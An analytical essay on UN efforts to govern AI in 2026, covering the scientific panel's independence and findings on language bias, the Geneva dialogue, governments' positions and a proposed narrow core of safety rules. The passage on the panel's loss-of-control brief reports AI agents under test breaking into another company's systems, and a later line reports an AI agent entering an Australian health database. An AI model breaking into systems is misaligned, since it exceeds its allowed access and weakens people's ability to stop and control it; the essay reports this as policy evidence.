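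Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The UN's climate panel illustrates both sides' reasoning. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. But they can also bargain over sentences they dislike, and the reports take six to seven years, by which time an AI report would describe systems no longer in use.

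Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly at large American technology firms, including one at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Members must disclose conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the panel for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without the amounts, and for not explaining how it settles disagreements. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such ties would have deprived the panel of people with inside knowledge of advanced systems. Disclosure is a reasonable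 compromise, but it helps only if outsiders can read what members and donors declare.

### What the panel found about culture

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also found that AI systems carry mainly assumptions from the English-speaking world and the Global North, which can marginalise most of the world's population.

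The evidence is strongest for language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test their models for only a small fraction of them. More than 1,000 languages remain unserved although they already have the digital and social foundations needed for inclusion. Even models built for dozens of languages work well in only a few, and recent studies do not show the gap narrowing. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

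The evidence for wider effects on culture is thinner, and the panel lists them among its evidence gaps. A model that translates badly into Tigrinya fails Tigrinya speakers, but that doesn't show that using it changes what they value. However, a study across 37 countries found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, possibly because the training data contains a lot of state media. Someone who asks a chatbot about such a country may therefore get the government's account of its people.

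Safeguards are already weaker in languages with little training data, and they may also not fit local habits. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A company that has tested its model only in English and only for credit card fraud knows little about how the model will behave in such a case. Safety testing thus requires some of the same linguistic and cultural knowledge as serving people well.

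### Two days in Geneva

The panel, citing UN trade officials, reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, let them take part. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that it drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Another count is 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa.

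The discussions had four themes, which included the social, cultural and linguistic effects of AI, the divides between countries, safety and human oversight. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that Lacina Koné, who heads an African alliance for digital development, told one session that people wanted improvements in their work, health care, schools and public services, and cared little about better AI for its own sake.

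In September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technology, lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop AI, govern it and benefit from it.
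- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Few governments would reject any of these, and none of them settles a dispute. The co-chairs noted in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University. They could record this because they wrote the summary themselves. If every delegation had needed to approve the text, the delegations would probably have replaced the admission with wording that all could accept.

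*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) concludes from the opening statements that countries are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The paper also lists Türkiye and Japan among those that left human rights out, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their positions in human rights law. But Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, so its silence in a short speech hardly means that it rejects them. The finding that nearly everyone raised access to AI is better supported, and this is the subject on which the paper expects the dialogue to produce commitments.

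### What governments asked for in New York

World leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China.

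Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made the most ambitious proposal, calling a common legal framework "long overdue" and urging countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have a chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, who delivered the president's speech, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance.

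Pakistan took a position in between. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, spoke at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which France had called. He took the calls to slow the most advanced systems seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies would control who gets the technology. Pakistan had made a similar demand about vaccines and virus samples in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement.

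Hardly any of the eleven speakers appealed to culture. India's foreign minister came closest when he defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its "national goals and priorities". Most of the others spoke about access to AI, a share in making its rules, or both. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to their minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it some bargaining power, though buyers need cobalt mainly for batteries and could find substitutes in time. These are short excerpts from long speeches, but they suggest that many governments outside the West worry more about exclusion than about foreign values. A treaty that protected cultural diversity but did not address computing power would not meet their demands.

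### A narrow common core

Nobody at these meetings defended AI that its operators cannot stop. One way to reconcile worldwide rules with cultural difference is therefore to limit the rules to preventing dangers that no culture defends, such as AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. Each country would decide for itself about matters such as privacy, speech and fairness.

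The argument is that these dangers cross borders, so no country can protect its own people alone. A government can require that a system can be switched off and still keep its own rules on obscenity or family life. People can also accept this requirement for different reasons. A Muslim jurist may hold that God made human beings responsible for the earth, a liberal may care about consent, and a party official in Beijing may care about order. This is the unforced consensus that Taylor hoped for, though on a much shorter list of requirements than human rights.

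In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on one of these dangers, loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines this as the point at which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts by itself. Researchers had long warned that it could happen if a system had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. The panel concluded that all three had come together that summer, when AI agents under test at one American company broke into the systems of another. People stopped the agents, but the panel does not take this as assurance that they could stop more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will remain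 controllable. Because a local failure could spread across borders, the panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

There are signs that countries could agree on such a core. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai says AI must always remain under human control. Twenty-two leaders backed an appeal by Finland and Norway for independent tests before release, common standards and a possible international institution. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. However, the American delegate told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

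Governments can agree about a danger and still fail to cooperate against it. In March 2020 no European government favored a shortage of masks, but several helped cause one in neighboring countries. A government that expects a rival to race ahead with AI may act the same way. Governments also disagree about how large the danger is, as Nigeria's remark about paranoia shows. A scientific panel can help more with this dispute, which is about facts, than with a dispute about values. The UN dialogue also can't address the whole danger, because it excludes military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to hurry.

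The list of shared dangers would also be hard to keep short. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners wanted the co-chairs to include bans on AI that adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but also on social scoring and mass surveillance by face or fingerprint. Many people have good reasons to want all of these bans, but governments defend their surveillance cameras, and a ban on surveillance would bring back the disputes that a narrow core is meant to avoid. A government could also stretch the list in its own favour. "Human control" might come to include a ministry's control over what a chatbot tells citizens, unless the text uses a definition as specific as the panel's, which concerns whether people can stop a machine.

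If the list leaves out surveillance, however, the core would do nothing for people who need protection from their own government, and officials might treat the missing subjects as closed to discussion. A narrow core is easier to defend as an addition to human rights law than as a replacement for it.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the protection of children stood out in the co-chairs' summary. Child protection may belong in the core of shared rules. The panel reports that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are increasing exponentially, and governments that agree on little else already condemn them. They could start with a shared procedure for removing the images, and see whether it works, long before they agree on how to test an advanced model.

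### Whom a safety core would serve

Dar's warning about gatekeeping applies even to the core. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Rules that restrict the most advanced AI could make that imbalance permanent. Many governments remember the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The other states agreed never to acquire any, in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, and they still complain that the five have not kept that promise.

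Costs could have the same effect without any bad intent. Suppose a developer must pay $20 million for safety tests before it releases a large model. A company that spends $2 billion on the model pays 1% more. A group of African universities with a budget of $40 million pays 50% more and probably gives up. A threshold based on computing power would solve much of this, because the universities' model would use far less than the leading companies' models and could be exempt. The EU and South Korea already use such thresholds for their strictest duties.

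Such a solution is harder to find for open models, which a supplier cannot take back. A country can adapt them to its languages and keep its data at home, but anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot see or stop this. If models became dangerous enough, a strict core would forbid their open release, and countries that had relied on open models would have to go back to renting from American or Chinese companies. The panel describes both sides of this choice but, in keeping with its mandate, does not recommend either.

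Some critics think the UN's remedies would deepen countries' dependence on American technology. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The panel mentions a proposed Global Fund on AI, through which countries and companies would pool resources, but spending that money on the same suppliers would leave them in control. Manushya Foundation (2026), a human rights group, accuses the panel of documenting concentrated power and then retreating to "market-friendly remedies".

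The objection has less force against rules about the leaders' conduct. A duty to report incidents, or to show that a model will stop when told to, falls first on the companies that build the most advanced systems, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Countries without such systems give up almost nothing and gain some protection. They need that protection. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an American company's AI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The objection is much stronger against rules that decide who may buy chips, download models or train new ones. Governments that doubt the leaders' motives could accept the rules on conduct now and demand a vote in any body that would administer the rules on access. Tying all safety duties to access could delay them, as a similar link has delayed the Pandemic Agreement.

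### What is due in 2027

On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second dialogue, which will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The panel will present its next annual report there. The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors, because the resolution requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These understandings need not be binding, and a text acceptable to all governments may contain little more than the four points from Geneva.

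The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended six results for the first two dialogues. The first is a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI, and another is a mechanism to make national rules interoperable. A narrow core of shared rules would fit naturally in the evaluation framework. That framework would need the cooperation of the companies that own the models, which can attend the dialogue but not vote on its outcome.

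The common understandings will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. The vote of 117 to 2 on the panel's members suggests that both would survive American opposition, though the panel would still have to assess mostly American systems.
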